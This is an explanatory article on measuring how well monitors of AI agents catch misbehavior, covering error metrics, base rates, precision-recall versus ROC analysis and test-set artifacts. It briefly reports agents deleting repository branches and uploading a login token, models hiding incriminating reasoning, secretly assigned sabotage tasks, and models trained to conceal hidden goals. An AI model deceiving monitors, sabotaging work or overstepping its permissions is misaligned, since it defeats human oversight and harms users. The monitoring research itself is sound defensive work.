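# How to evaluate AI misbehavior monitors when dangerous cases are rare and contrived

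## What a monitor does and how its errors are counted

A misbehavior monitor is a model or classifier that reads the record of an AI system's behavior and scores how suspicious it is or flags it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly wider definition that covers any trusted system that flags specific behaviors in another, usually more powerful, model. AI companies run monitors mostly on agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps by calling tools, for instance to run a command, edit a file or send an email. The record of an agent's run is called a transcript, and it contains the instructions, the messages, the tool calls and their results, and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before acting.

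The obvious alternative to a monitor is to have a person approve each step, but people get tired of doing this. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company also keeps an internal log of things its agents should not have done. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. These agents were overeager, but developers also want monitors to catch worse behavior, such as deliberate sabotage, deception, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while behaving cooperatively to avoid detection.

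### What monitors read and what they return

An action-only monitor gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, usually with the results, but none of the agent's reasoning. A reasoning-only monitor gets only the written reasoning (the chain of thought), and a full-context monitor gets everything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers report how well monitoring works under all three conditions, since comparing them shows how much the reasoning adds.

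Reading a model's reasoning can help a monitor catch misbehavior because models often state their intentions there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives examples of models that exploit flaws in their training rewards or manipulate data to get a result, and often say so in their reasoning. But this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

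An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from what its Claude Code monitor reads so that a persuasive excuse cannot sway its verdict. It also removes tool results, mainly because they can contain hostile instructions. Restoring both made the monitor worse on a test set of overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls lowered the miss rate further, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

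A monitor may answer only yes or no, but most research monitors return a number. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, ask the monitor for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and record a 5 whenever it fails to give a usable one. They found that scores worked much better than yes-or-no answers when false alarms had to be few. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a transcript.

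Monitors also differ in when they check an agent's work. A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on several subscription plans according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, works this way. A blocked agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route, and after three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the system hands over to the user. A reviewing monitor reads transcripts after the work is done and passes suspicious ones to people. OpenAI uses this kind of monitor for its internal coding agents, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it covered tens of millions of transcripts in five months. Review comes too late to prevent the action, but it can draw on the whole transcript. A false alarm from a blocking monitor typically makes the agent retry, while one from a reviewing monitor takes up a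 person's time.

Three types of monitor will come up repeatedly.

- A **prompted language model** is an ordinary language model with instructions to look for suspicious behavior. Changing the monitor can be as simple as rewriting the instructions.
- A **trained classifier** is a model whose internal weights developers have adjusted on labeled examples. Storf and colleagues trained an open model, Kimi K2.6, on 2,000 transcripts, and found no significant gain over choosing the best of 15 prompts for the same model.
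- A **probe** is a small model, sometimes just a logistic regression, that reads the activations of the monitored model, meaning the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out why probes are cheap: the monitored model has already computed the activations, so the only extra cost is the probe itself. Their own probes look for harmful requests from users and not for misbehavior by the model, but the mechanism is the same.

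Developers can also combine types of monitors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

### Counting errors at one threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each transcript a score from 1 to 5, and an evaluator runs it on 200 transcripts, of which 100 are bad and 100 benign. The evaluator knows which are which. (That is a large assumption in practice, but take it as given for now.) With the threshold at 3, the monitor flags every transcript that scores 4 or 5. The numbers here are invented:

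| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The usual measures all come from these four cells.

- **Recall** is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- The **miss rate** is one minus recall, here 20%. Some sources call it the false negative rate.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags: 10/100, or 10%.
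- **Precision** is the share of flagged transcripts that are bad: 80/90, or about 89%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all transcripts that the monitor gets right: (80 + 90)/200, or 85%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. The first is 10 of the 100 benign transcripts, or 10%, and the second is 10 of the 90 flags, or about 11%, which is one minus precision. They are close here only because the evaluator chose equal numbers of bad and benign transcripts. Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, whereas precision and accuracy use both, so precision and accuracy change with the base rate (the share of all transcripts that are bad) even when the monitor behaves the same.

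A false positive rate per action is a different quantity from one per transcript, so readers also need to know what an evaluation counts as one example. Storf and colleagues count whole transcripts, while Hollinsworth and colleagues count steps, each consisting of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. Anthropic counts single actions, and its complete Claude Code pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If a harmless session contained 100 such calls and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block would be 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figure may well be lower.

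### Moving the threshold

The table above describes the monitor at one threshold. Suppose the scores behind it were distributed like this:

| Score | Bad transcripts | Benign transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 40 |

Lowering the threshold one score at a time gives a different set of errors each time:

| Monitor flags | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
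|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 5 only | 50% | 1% | 98% | 74.5% |
| Scores 4 and 5 | 80% | 10% | 89% | 85% |
| Scores 3 to 5 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| Scores 2 to 5 | 96% | 60% | 62% | 68% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Each row catches more bad transcripts than the row above it, but also raises more false alarms. Which row to use depends on how much harm a miss would do, how much trouble a false alarm would cause, and how many flags people can examine.

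Anthropic's two-stage pipeline shows the same trade-off. The first stage answers yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking, and the second stage more carefully rechecks whatever the first flagged. By itself, the first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

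The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis, with a point for each threshold. In the example, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, then passes through (0.01, 0.50), (0.10, 0.80), (0.30, 0.90) and (0.60, 0.96) before ending at (1, 1). If a monitor assigned scores at random, its curve would lie on the diagonal, with recall equal to the false positive rate at every threshold. A perfect monitor's curve would pass through the top left corner.

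AUROC is the area under this curve. It is also the probability that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random benign one, counting a tie as half, and this definition is easier to use. The example has 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. Each of the 50 bad transcripts with a score of 5 scores higher than 99 benign ones and ties with one, which adds 50 × 99.5 = 4,975. Each of the 30 with a score of 4 scores higher than 90 and ties with nine, which adds 30 × 94.5 = 2,835. The remaining groups add 800, 330 and 80. The total is 9,020, so the AUROC is 9,020 / 10,000 = 0.902, which is also the area under the straight lines joining the points. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

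AUROC depends only on recall and the false positive rate, so it does not change with the base rate. But it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, 0.671 of the 0.902 comes from the part of the curve where the monitor flags more than 30% of benign transcripts. Storf and colleagues therefore use a partial AUROC, which takes only the area up to a false positive rate of 20% and divides it by 0.20. On this measure, a perfect monitor still scores 1, a random one scores 0.1, and the example monitor scores about 0.72.

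Evaluators can also fix the false positive rate and report recall at that rate. The choice of measure can change how large a difference looks. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents receive a secret harmful assignment alongside an ordinary one, the best probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built reached an AUROC of 0.987. The strongest text monitor limited to actions reached 0.977, a difference of 0.01. But on the agent where the gap was widest, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3, at a false positive rate of 1%, across SHADE-Arena and a second set of tasks.

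### Where the bad transcripts come from

Ordinary use produces plenty of benign transcripts, but bad ones are hard to get, mainly because current models seldom sabotage or deceive unless someone sets them up to do it. Both Storf and colleagues and Hollinsworth and colleagues give this as their reason for inducing the behavior. When a bad case does occur in ordinary use, someone has to notice it, save the transcript and label it. Scheming by definition involves concealment, so the recorded cases probably overrepresent clumsy attempts. Anthropic's set of real overeager actions has 52 items, taken from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

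Serious incidents do happen, but there are too few of them to estimate a monitor's miss rate with any precision. Davies and Bearman describe one, the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident of 2026, as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents.

Natural cases are those in which a model misbehaved without anyone asking or training it to do so for a test. Because these cases are rare, evaluators also construct cases in several ways.

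The most common method is to instruct the agent to misbehave. Storf and colleagues built a set of 7,500 transcripts this way, half bad and half benign. They gave every agent an ordinary task and, for the bad half, also a secret malicious one, such as inserting a backdoor while setting up cloud storage. They deleted the secret instruction from the transcript before the monitor read it, and automatically checked whether the sabotage had worked. They left out the runs where the agent received the malicious task but did not complete it, which were about 49% of the runs with a malicious task.

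Evaluators can also train a model to misbehave. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it when asked. Another method is to edit existing conversations. The same group made most of the training data for their probes by appending a question to existing conversations, such as whether the assistant had answered accurately, followed by a true or a false reply. The most artificial method is to have a language model write the whole transcript, including the tool results, without running an agent.

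Evaluators can construct more dangerous cases than they can find, which lets them estimate a monitor's miss rate more precisely. Anthropic's pipeline missed 17% of 52 natural cases, or about nine, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The company also generated 1,000 attempts to send data out of a system without permission. The pipeline missed 5.7% of those, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. The miss rate is much lower on the constructed cases, but the two sets contain different kinds of misbehavior, so the difference could come from the construction, the kind of misbehavior, or both.

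So a typical published score comes from a test set in which half the transcripts are bad and the bad ones are constructed. The score might not hold up at real base rates, where bad transcripts may be one in many thousands, or on natural cases, which nobody designed for a test.

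## The effect of rare cases on a monitor's metrics

A monitor can do well on a test set in which half the transcripts are bad, yet almost all its alarms can be false in deployment, where bad transcripts are rare. This can happen even if its true and false positive rates stay the same, because precision (the share of alarms that are correct) falls as bad transcripts become rarer.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

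Write p for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen transcript is bad and the monitor flags it is p × recall. The chance that it is benign and the monitor flags it anyway is (1 − p) × FPR. Every flag is one or the other, so the share of flags that are bad is

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

By Bayes' theorem, a monitor's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, depends on how common bad transcripts are. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts, 10 of them bad, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 bad transcripts and about 10,000 of the 999,990 benign ones, so its precision is about 0.09%. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and benign transcripts, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 98.9%.

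The formula can also be written in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged transcript is bad equal the odds before the flag multiplied by recall/FPR. Here that ratio is 90, so a flag is strong evidence. But the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 1,111. To reach even odds at 90% recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 9 in a million. Better recall alone can't produce even odds, because perfect recall would add only one true alarm and leave the 10,000 false ones.

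The table gives the precision of a monitor with 90% recall at several base rates and false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Half bad | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 90% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 99.999% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 90% | 47% |

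The false positive rate falls by a factor of 1,000 from the top of the table to the bottom, but the "half bad" column barely changes. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a very poor measure of the false positive rate, which matters most in use.

Three of the figures in the top row also appear in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), which works through a hypothetical defense against deepfake callers. The paper recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because nobody knows the real one exactly. For monitors, the base rate could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten. When precision is low, a tenfold error in the base rate produces roughly a tenfold error in precision.

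### The same problem in intrusion detection

Security researchers ran into this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack in a computer network's logs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small site that writes a million log records a day and experiences two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, a detector with 70% recall would have 58% real alarms.

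The base-rate fallacy, also called base-rate neglect, is the mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson assumed the site had one security officer, who probably had other duties. At 1 false alarm in 1,000 events, the officer would face about 100 false alarms a day. It might barely be possible to check them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would stop paying attention anyway. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which seemed to show that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings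 are false.

Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the target. Even the good results were open to doubt, because in the largest test the attacks differed between the training and test data but the benign traffic did not. Axelsson suspected that this hid false alarms. A monitor's false alarms could be hidden in the same way if its developers tune and test it on similar benign transcripts.

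Low precision also makes it hard for the operator to decide how to respond to signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes using "waiting-time policies" instead.

### What counts as one case

Axelsson defined one event as ten log records, but considered the definition an open problem because it is unclear how much data a detector must see before it can be said to have missed something. The choice matters even more for AI agents, because their runs can be very long.

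Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign actions. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one action in a benign run of 500 is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per action. If false alarms cluster in a few unusual but harmless runs, the share of benign runs flagged may be well below 39%, but measuring it requires data on whole runs.

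Long runs can also make recall look better than it is. If an evaluator counts a bad run as caught whenever the monitor flags anything in it, a monitor that cannot recognize misbehavior would still be credited with catching about 39% of bad runs of this length, usually by flagging the wrong action. Recall per run therefore means little without the false positive rate per run. Similarly, a false positive rate per action does not belong in the same formula as a base rate per transcript.

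### Carrying a test result over to real use

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how badly precision carries over from one setting to another. Their case comes from finance. A program scans futures prices for sudden moves to find the moments when important economic news came out, and official release dates show which detections were real. They ran it on three sets of candidate times:

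| Candidates that were real announcements | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 82% | 91% |
| 10.5% | 18.3% |

An analyst who averaged the first two precisions would have expected about 95.5% on the last set, more than five times the true figure. Bayes' formula gave 17.7%, which is close to the true figure, but Huang and colleagues used the recall they had measured on the last set, which a forecaster would not have. With the average recall from the other two sets, the formula gives about 20%, which is still much closer than 95.5%.

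*PreAct-Bench* (2026) makes the same correction for AI monitors. In this benchmark, a monitor sees the early steps of an agent's plan, none of them openly unethical, and predicts whether the plan will end in an unethical action. Its Precision@π is the formula above with an assumed base rate π of 8%. That is roughly the share of chatbot queries that are malicious, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At this base rate, Gemma3-27B caught 86% of the bad plans with a precision of 35%, and GPT-5.4 caught 69% with a precision of 100%. None of the seven models in the main comparison caught at least 75% of the bad plans with a precision of at least 70%.

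A base rate of 8% is probably far too high for sabotage or scheming. Gemma3-27B's results imply a false positive rate of roughly 14%. If 1 plan in 100,000 were bad, only about 1 in 16,000 of its flags would be right. GPT-5.4's perfect precision means that it raised no false alarms in the test, but even a thousand benign cases without one are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%. At 1 in 100,000, that would put its precision at about 0.2%. (Measuring very low false positive rates takes a great many benign transcripts.)

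The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in real use as in the test, and they may not be. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and language models that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. Rewording the prompt could change a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41% to 76% when the genuine references were to more recent papers. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September with the same prompt and test set, which Kim and colleagues attribute to changes in the service behind the model's name. The model's recall also rose, but at a base rate of 2% its precision would still have fallen from about 18% to 11%.

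Errors can also go the other way. Ho and colleagues note that a test full of deliberately difficult benign cases may exaggerate the false alarms a system would raise on ordinary traffic. To estimate precision in use, evaluators should therefore measure the false positive rate on the company's own benign transcripts, or at least on similar ones.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the easiest measure to dismiss, because a rule that never flags anything would classify about 99.999% of the million transcripts correctly, compared with about 99% for the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

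F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals 2 × true alarms / (2 × true alarms + false alarms + misses). The example monitor has an F1 of 0.94 on a balanced test set and 0.002 on the million transcripts. F1 changes with the base rate because precision does, and a different base rate can change which of two monitors has the higher F1. On HALLMARK, where about half the references are fake, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an F1 of 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.63. If only 2% were fake, the same recall and false positive rates would give DeepSeek an F1 of about 0.05 and Gemini about 0.24.

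Balanced test sets can also reward indiscriminate flagging. A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall and 50% precision on such a set, which gives it an F1 of 0.667. Two small models on *PreAct-Bench*, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct and Gemma3-4B, average exactly 0.667, so they were probably flagging nearly everything. GPT-OSS-120B has a lower average F1, 0.455, although about 90% of its flags would be right at the benchmark's assumed base rate.

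AUROC does not change with the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing results from different test sets. But it can hide the difference that matters most when bad transcripts are rare. For example, suppose two hypothetical monitors score the same million transcripts, 10 of which are bad. Monitor A scores 5 of the bad transcripts above every benign one and the other 5 at random. Monitor B scores all 10 above 90% of the benign transcripts but cannot tell them apart from the remaining 10%.

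| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Partial AUROC, up to a false positive rate of 20% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, balanced test set | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, 10 bad in a million | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 10% | 55% | 100% |
| Recall at a false positive rate of 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% |
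| Bad transcripts among the 100 highest scores | 5 | 0.01 on average |

Monitor B has a much higher AUROC, but if people can read only 100 transcripts, Monitor A finds half the misbehavior and Monitor B almost certainly finds none. Restricting AUROC to false positive rates below 20% does not help, because a 20% false positive rate means about 200,000 false alarms in a million transcripts.

This example is extreme, and real monitors will usually differ less, but it shows that a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a monitor will be useful at a low base rate.

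### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at each threshold. The area under it (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect monitor and about equal to the base rate for one that scores at random. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommended these plots for data with many more negatives than positives. They argued that ROC plots can mislead for such data because readers draw the wrong conclusion from a low false positive rate.

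In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' belief that AUPRC is a better measure than AUROC whenever positives are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Their main argument rests on how the two metrics are computed. AUROC is 1 minus the average, over all bad transcripts, of the share of benign transcripts that score higher. AUPRC is computed the same way, except that each share is first divided by the share of all transcripts that score above the same bad one, and multiplied by the overall share of benign transcripts. Few transcripts score above a bad one near the top of the ranking, so the divisor there is small and false alarms count much more. Suppose a benign transcript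 ranks just above a bad one, and an improved monitor swaps them. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount wherever it happens in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top.

On this view, the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody yet knows how people will use them. They also recommend it when misses are especially harmful, as in early cancer screening, because the threshold will then probably be low. AUPRC suits cases where false alarms are worse than misses and only the top few candidates get any follow-up, as in their example of choosing molecules for expensive drug trials.

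The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss plots, which people read to judge how a classifier will perform. McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under the curve to choose between models, but accept that the curves can be useful for communication.

Neither recommendation fully fits misbehavior monitors. A missed case can do great harm, which would favor AUROC. But people can review only a few flags, so the threshold has to be high, and mistakes near the top of the ranking matter most. That favors AUPRC, provided that the evaluator computes it at a realistic base rate. On a balanced test set, Monitor B has the higher AUPRC as well as the higher AUROC.

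McDermott and colleagues also report that AUPRC tends to rise more when a model improves on groups where positives are more common. In one of their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and repeatedly choosing the changes with the best AUPRC made the ranking within the 1% group worse. If some kinds of agent misbehave more often than others, a developer who selects monitors by AUPRC might similarly end up with one that works well on the agents that misbehave most often but less well on the others.

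### Fixing the number of false alarms

A company will run its monitor at one or a few thresholds. It needs to know how much misbehavior the monitor catches at those thresholds, which it could measure directly instead of using either area.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate, so evaluators can measure it on a test set with many bad transcripts. But the right false positive rate is hard to choose. A rate of 1% is common in research, but it allows 10,000 false alarms per million harmless transcripts. The ranking of two monitors can also change with the rate, because a monitor that catches every bad transcript at 10% may catch almost none at 0.01%. Evaluators who don't know where the threshold will be set should report recall at several rates, including some low enough for real use.

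To measure recall at a fixed review budget, evaluators set the monitor's threshold according to how many flags people can examine. If reviewers can read 100 transcripts out of every million, the threshold goes just below the hundredth-highest score. When misbehavior is rare, nearly all of those flags will be false, so the false positive rate will be close to 100 in a million, or 0.01%. An advantage of this metric is that evaluators must state how many transcripts there are and how many of them people will read.

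It is a common mistake to quote a monitor's recall when it raises more flags than reviewers can check. Suppose 10 in a million transcripts are bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about 10,009 of the million, including 9 bad ones. If reviewers pick 100 flagged transcripts at random, they will read 0.09 bad ones on average, so recall after review is at most 0.9%. Starting with the highest scores might do much better, but the 90% figure isn't enough to tell how much.

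Using a review budget makes results harder to compare between companies, because the budget depends on the number of transcripts and the size of the team. It also means counting a bad transcript as caught once a person has opened it, which is optimistic because people miss rare cases too.

### Counting the costs

With a budget, the number of reviewers is already fixed. Expected cost can help decide what that number should be. It is the number of misses times the harm of each, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of each. A closely related measure, net benefit, is the number of true alarms minus the weighted number of false alarms, where the weight is the cost of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one.

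Suppose that reviewing a flag costs $20 and that the monitor has two possible thresholds. The figures are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Flags per million transcripts | 105 | 10,009 |
| Bad transcripts caught, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 0.09% |
| Cost of review | $2,100 | $200,180 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 4 more bad transcripts for an extra $198,000, or about $50,000 each. This is the right number for the decision, rather than the loose threshold's average of about $22,000 per bad transcript caught. The loose threshold is worth it if catching a bad transcript prevents more than $50,000 of harm on average, even though more than 99.9% of its flags are false. Harm that large seems plausible for sabotage of important software, and much less so for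 an agent that deletes a few backed-up files.

Low precision alone is not a reason to reject a monitor. Ho and colleagues make the same point about deepfake defenses, where many more false alarms may be acceptable if each one leads to a phone call to confirm a large transfer than if each one blocks a routine call. False alarms are also less of a burden when a blocking monitor only makes the agent retry than when a person has to review each flag.

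Expected cost is probably the best measure in principle because it takes everything else into account, but it needs a base rate and a value for harm prevented. For catastrophic misbehavior, both may be little better than guesses. The simple version also weights every false alarm equally. If Axelsson was right that people stop taking a noisy alarm seriously, each extra false alarm makes them more likely to dismiss a real one, and the calculation above is too favorable to the loose threshold.

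### How far low base rates can be overcome

A balanced test set can show which monitor will have the higher precision at a given threshold when misbehavior is rare, as long as recall and the false positive rate carry over. At any base rate, the monitor with the higher ratio of recall to false positive rate has the higher precision. Kim and colleagues show this with their citation checkers. As the share of fake references rises from 0.5% to 30%, Claude Opus 4.7's precision climbs from 2.9% to 71.6%, but the model stays ahead of the same three others throughout.

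A better ratio does not always mean a better monitor, though:

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | Ratio | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 10.7% |
| Lookup of document identifiers only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best ratio here but misses more than half of the fake references. Claude Opus 4.7 catches far more but raises more false alarms. When 2% of references are fake, using Opus instead of Gemini adds about 12 false alarms for each extra fake it catches. When half are fake, it adds only about one for every four extra fakes. The better choice therefore depends on the base rate and on how bad a miss is. Kim and colleagues likewise advise venues with few reviewers to favor a low false positive rate. They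 advise favoring recall when a miss is much worse than a false alarm or when people can filter out the false alarms later.

A second stage of review can raise precision greatly. In the million-transcript example, about 1 in 1,112 flagged transcripts is bad, compared with 1 in 100,000 overall, so a second monitor that reads only flagged transcripts can reach a much higher precision with the same error rates. If it has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on those transcripts, about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.09% to 7.5%. But this assumes that the monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two language models may well flag the same benign transcripts. If the second monitor flagged 20% of the false alarms it received, precision would rise only to about 0.4%.

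Results from real two-stage systems are encouraging, though not quite as good as in the independent case. The second stage of Anthropic's Claude Code monitor removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also increased the number of misses. Kim and colleagues built a different kind of cascade, where a rule-based program settles the clear cases and a language model examines only the uncertain ones (237 of 1,119 references). With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade caught 99% of the fake references with a false positive rate of 3.7%. When Sonnet instead checked every reference and could call the program as a tool, it caught just as many fakes but wrongly flagged 43% of the genuine references. At a base rate of 2%, the cascade's precision would be about 35%, while the precision of Sonnet checking every reference would be below 5%. Kim and colleagues treat the cascade's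 result as an upper bound because they developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark.

Companies can also raise the base rate by choosing what to monitor. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting some checks to high-value decisions. Suppose that 5 of the 10 bad transcripts are among the 10,000 in which an agent handled passwords or changed live systems. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 4 or 5 of them along with about 100 benign transcripts, for a precision of about 4%. The other 5 bad transcripts would go unmonitored, so this works only if the company can tell in advance where serious harm is likely.

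## What trivial baselines reveal about test sets

Bayes' theorem can correct a monitor's precision for the base rate, but only if the monitor's measured recall and false positive rate are right. Both can look too good when the bad transcripts in a test set differ from the benign ones in some way unrelated to misbehavior. For example, if the sabotaged runs are all longer than the honest ones, a monitor could separate them by length alone.

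An easy way to look for this problem is to run a trivial baseline, a detector too simple to recognize misbehavior, on the same test set. If a monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and a word count reaches 0.95 on the same transcripts, the monitor's score is weak evidence that it can recognize sabotage.

A trivial baseline can score well because of class imbalance. For example, when misbehavior is rare, a rule that never flags anything has high accuracy. This is a flaw in the metric, and a better metric fixes it. The same rule has a recall of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

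A baseline can also score well because of an artifact, a difference between the two classes that comes from how someone built the test set. The bad transcripts may be longer, contain certain words, follow a different format or come from a different source. Changing the metric doesn't help with an artifact, because the baseline does tell the two classes apart in that test set, even though it might not do so anywhere else.

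### Three older cases

The best-documented case comes from intrusion detection. In 1999 DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a test for which MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of a small government network. Real traffic is hard to publish because it contains private emails and passwords. According to *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, eight sites took part and the test included more than 200 instances of 58 attack types.

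Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, built a detector for this data that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It reads a single byte from the first packet of each incoming connection. It records the values that occur in attack-free training traffic, then raises an alarm whenever a new value appears. When it read the third byte of the sender's address, it found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation found 40% to 55%, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. The comparison is rough, because the organizers scored each of those systems only on the attacks it was designed to detect.

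The detector worked because the simulated traffic was too regular. Only 29 client addresses appeared in two weeks of attack-free traffic, so a new address usually meant an attack. Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses in traffic from a real university server, and 45% of them appeared in only one connection. They also found that many hostile packets in the simulated traffic had a "time to live" value (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel) one lower than ordinary packets had. They believe this is because the laboratory generated attacks and ordinary traffic on different machines.

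To remove the artifacts, Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic. The address detector then found no attacks, and LERAD, a more sophisticated detector they had developed, fell from 87 attacks to 30. They also judged whether each LERAD detection made sense given how the attack worked. Detections that made sense fell from 49 to 25, and the others fell from 38 to 5. LERAD therefore had some real ability, but much less than its original score suggested.

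Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found a similar weakness in tests for spotting unusual events in time series, such as records of taxi demand. They called a problem trivial if one line of basic MATLAB code could solve it, typically by flagging any point where the value jumps by more than a set amount. Such lines solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a popular benchmark from Yahoo (44 of the 67 real series and 272 of the 300 synthetic ones). Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series separately, so the result shows that a simple rule exists for each solved series, not that anyone could have picked it in advance.

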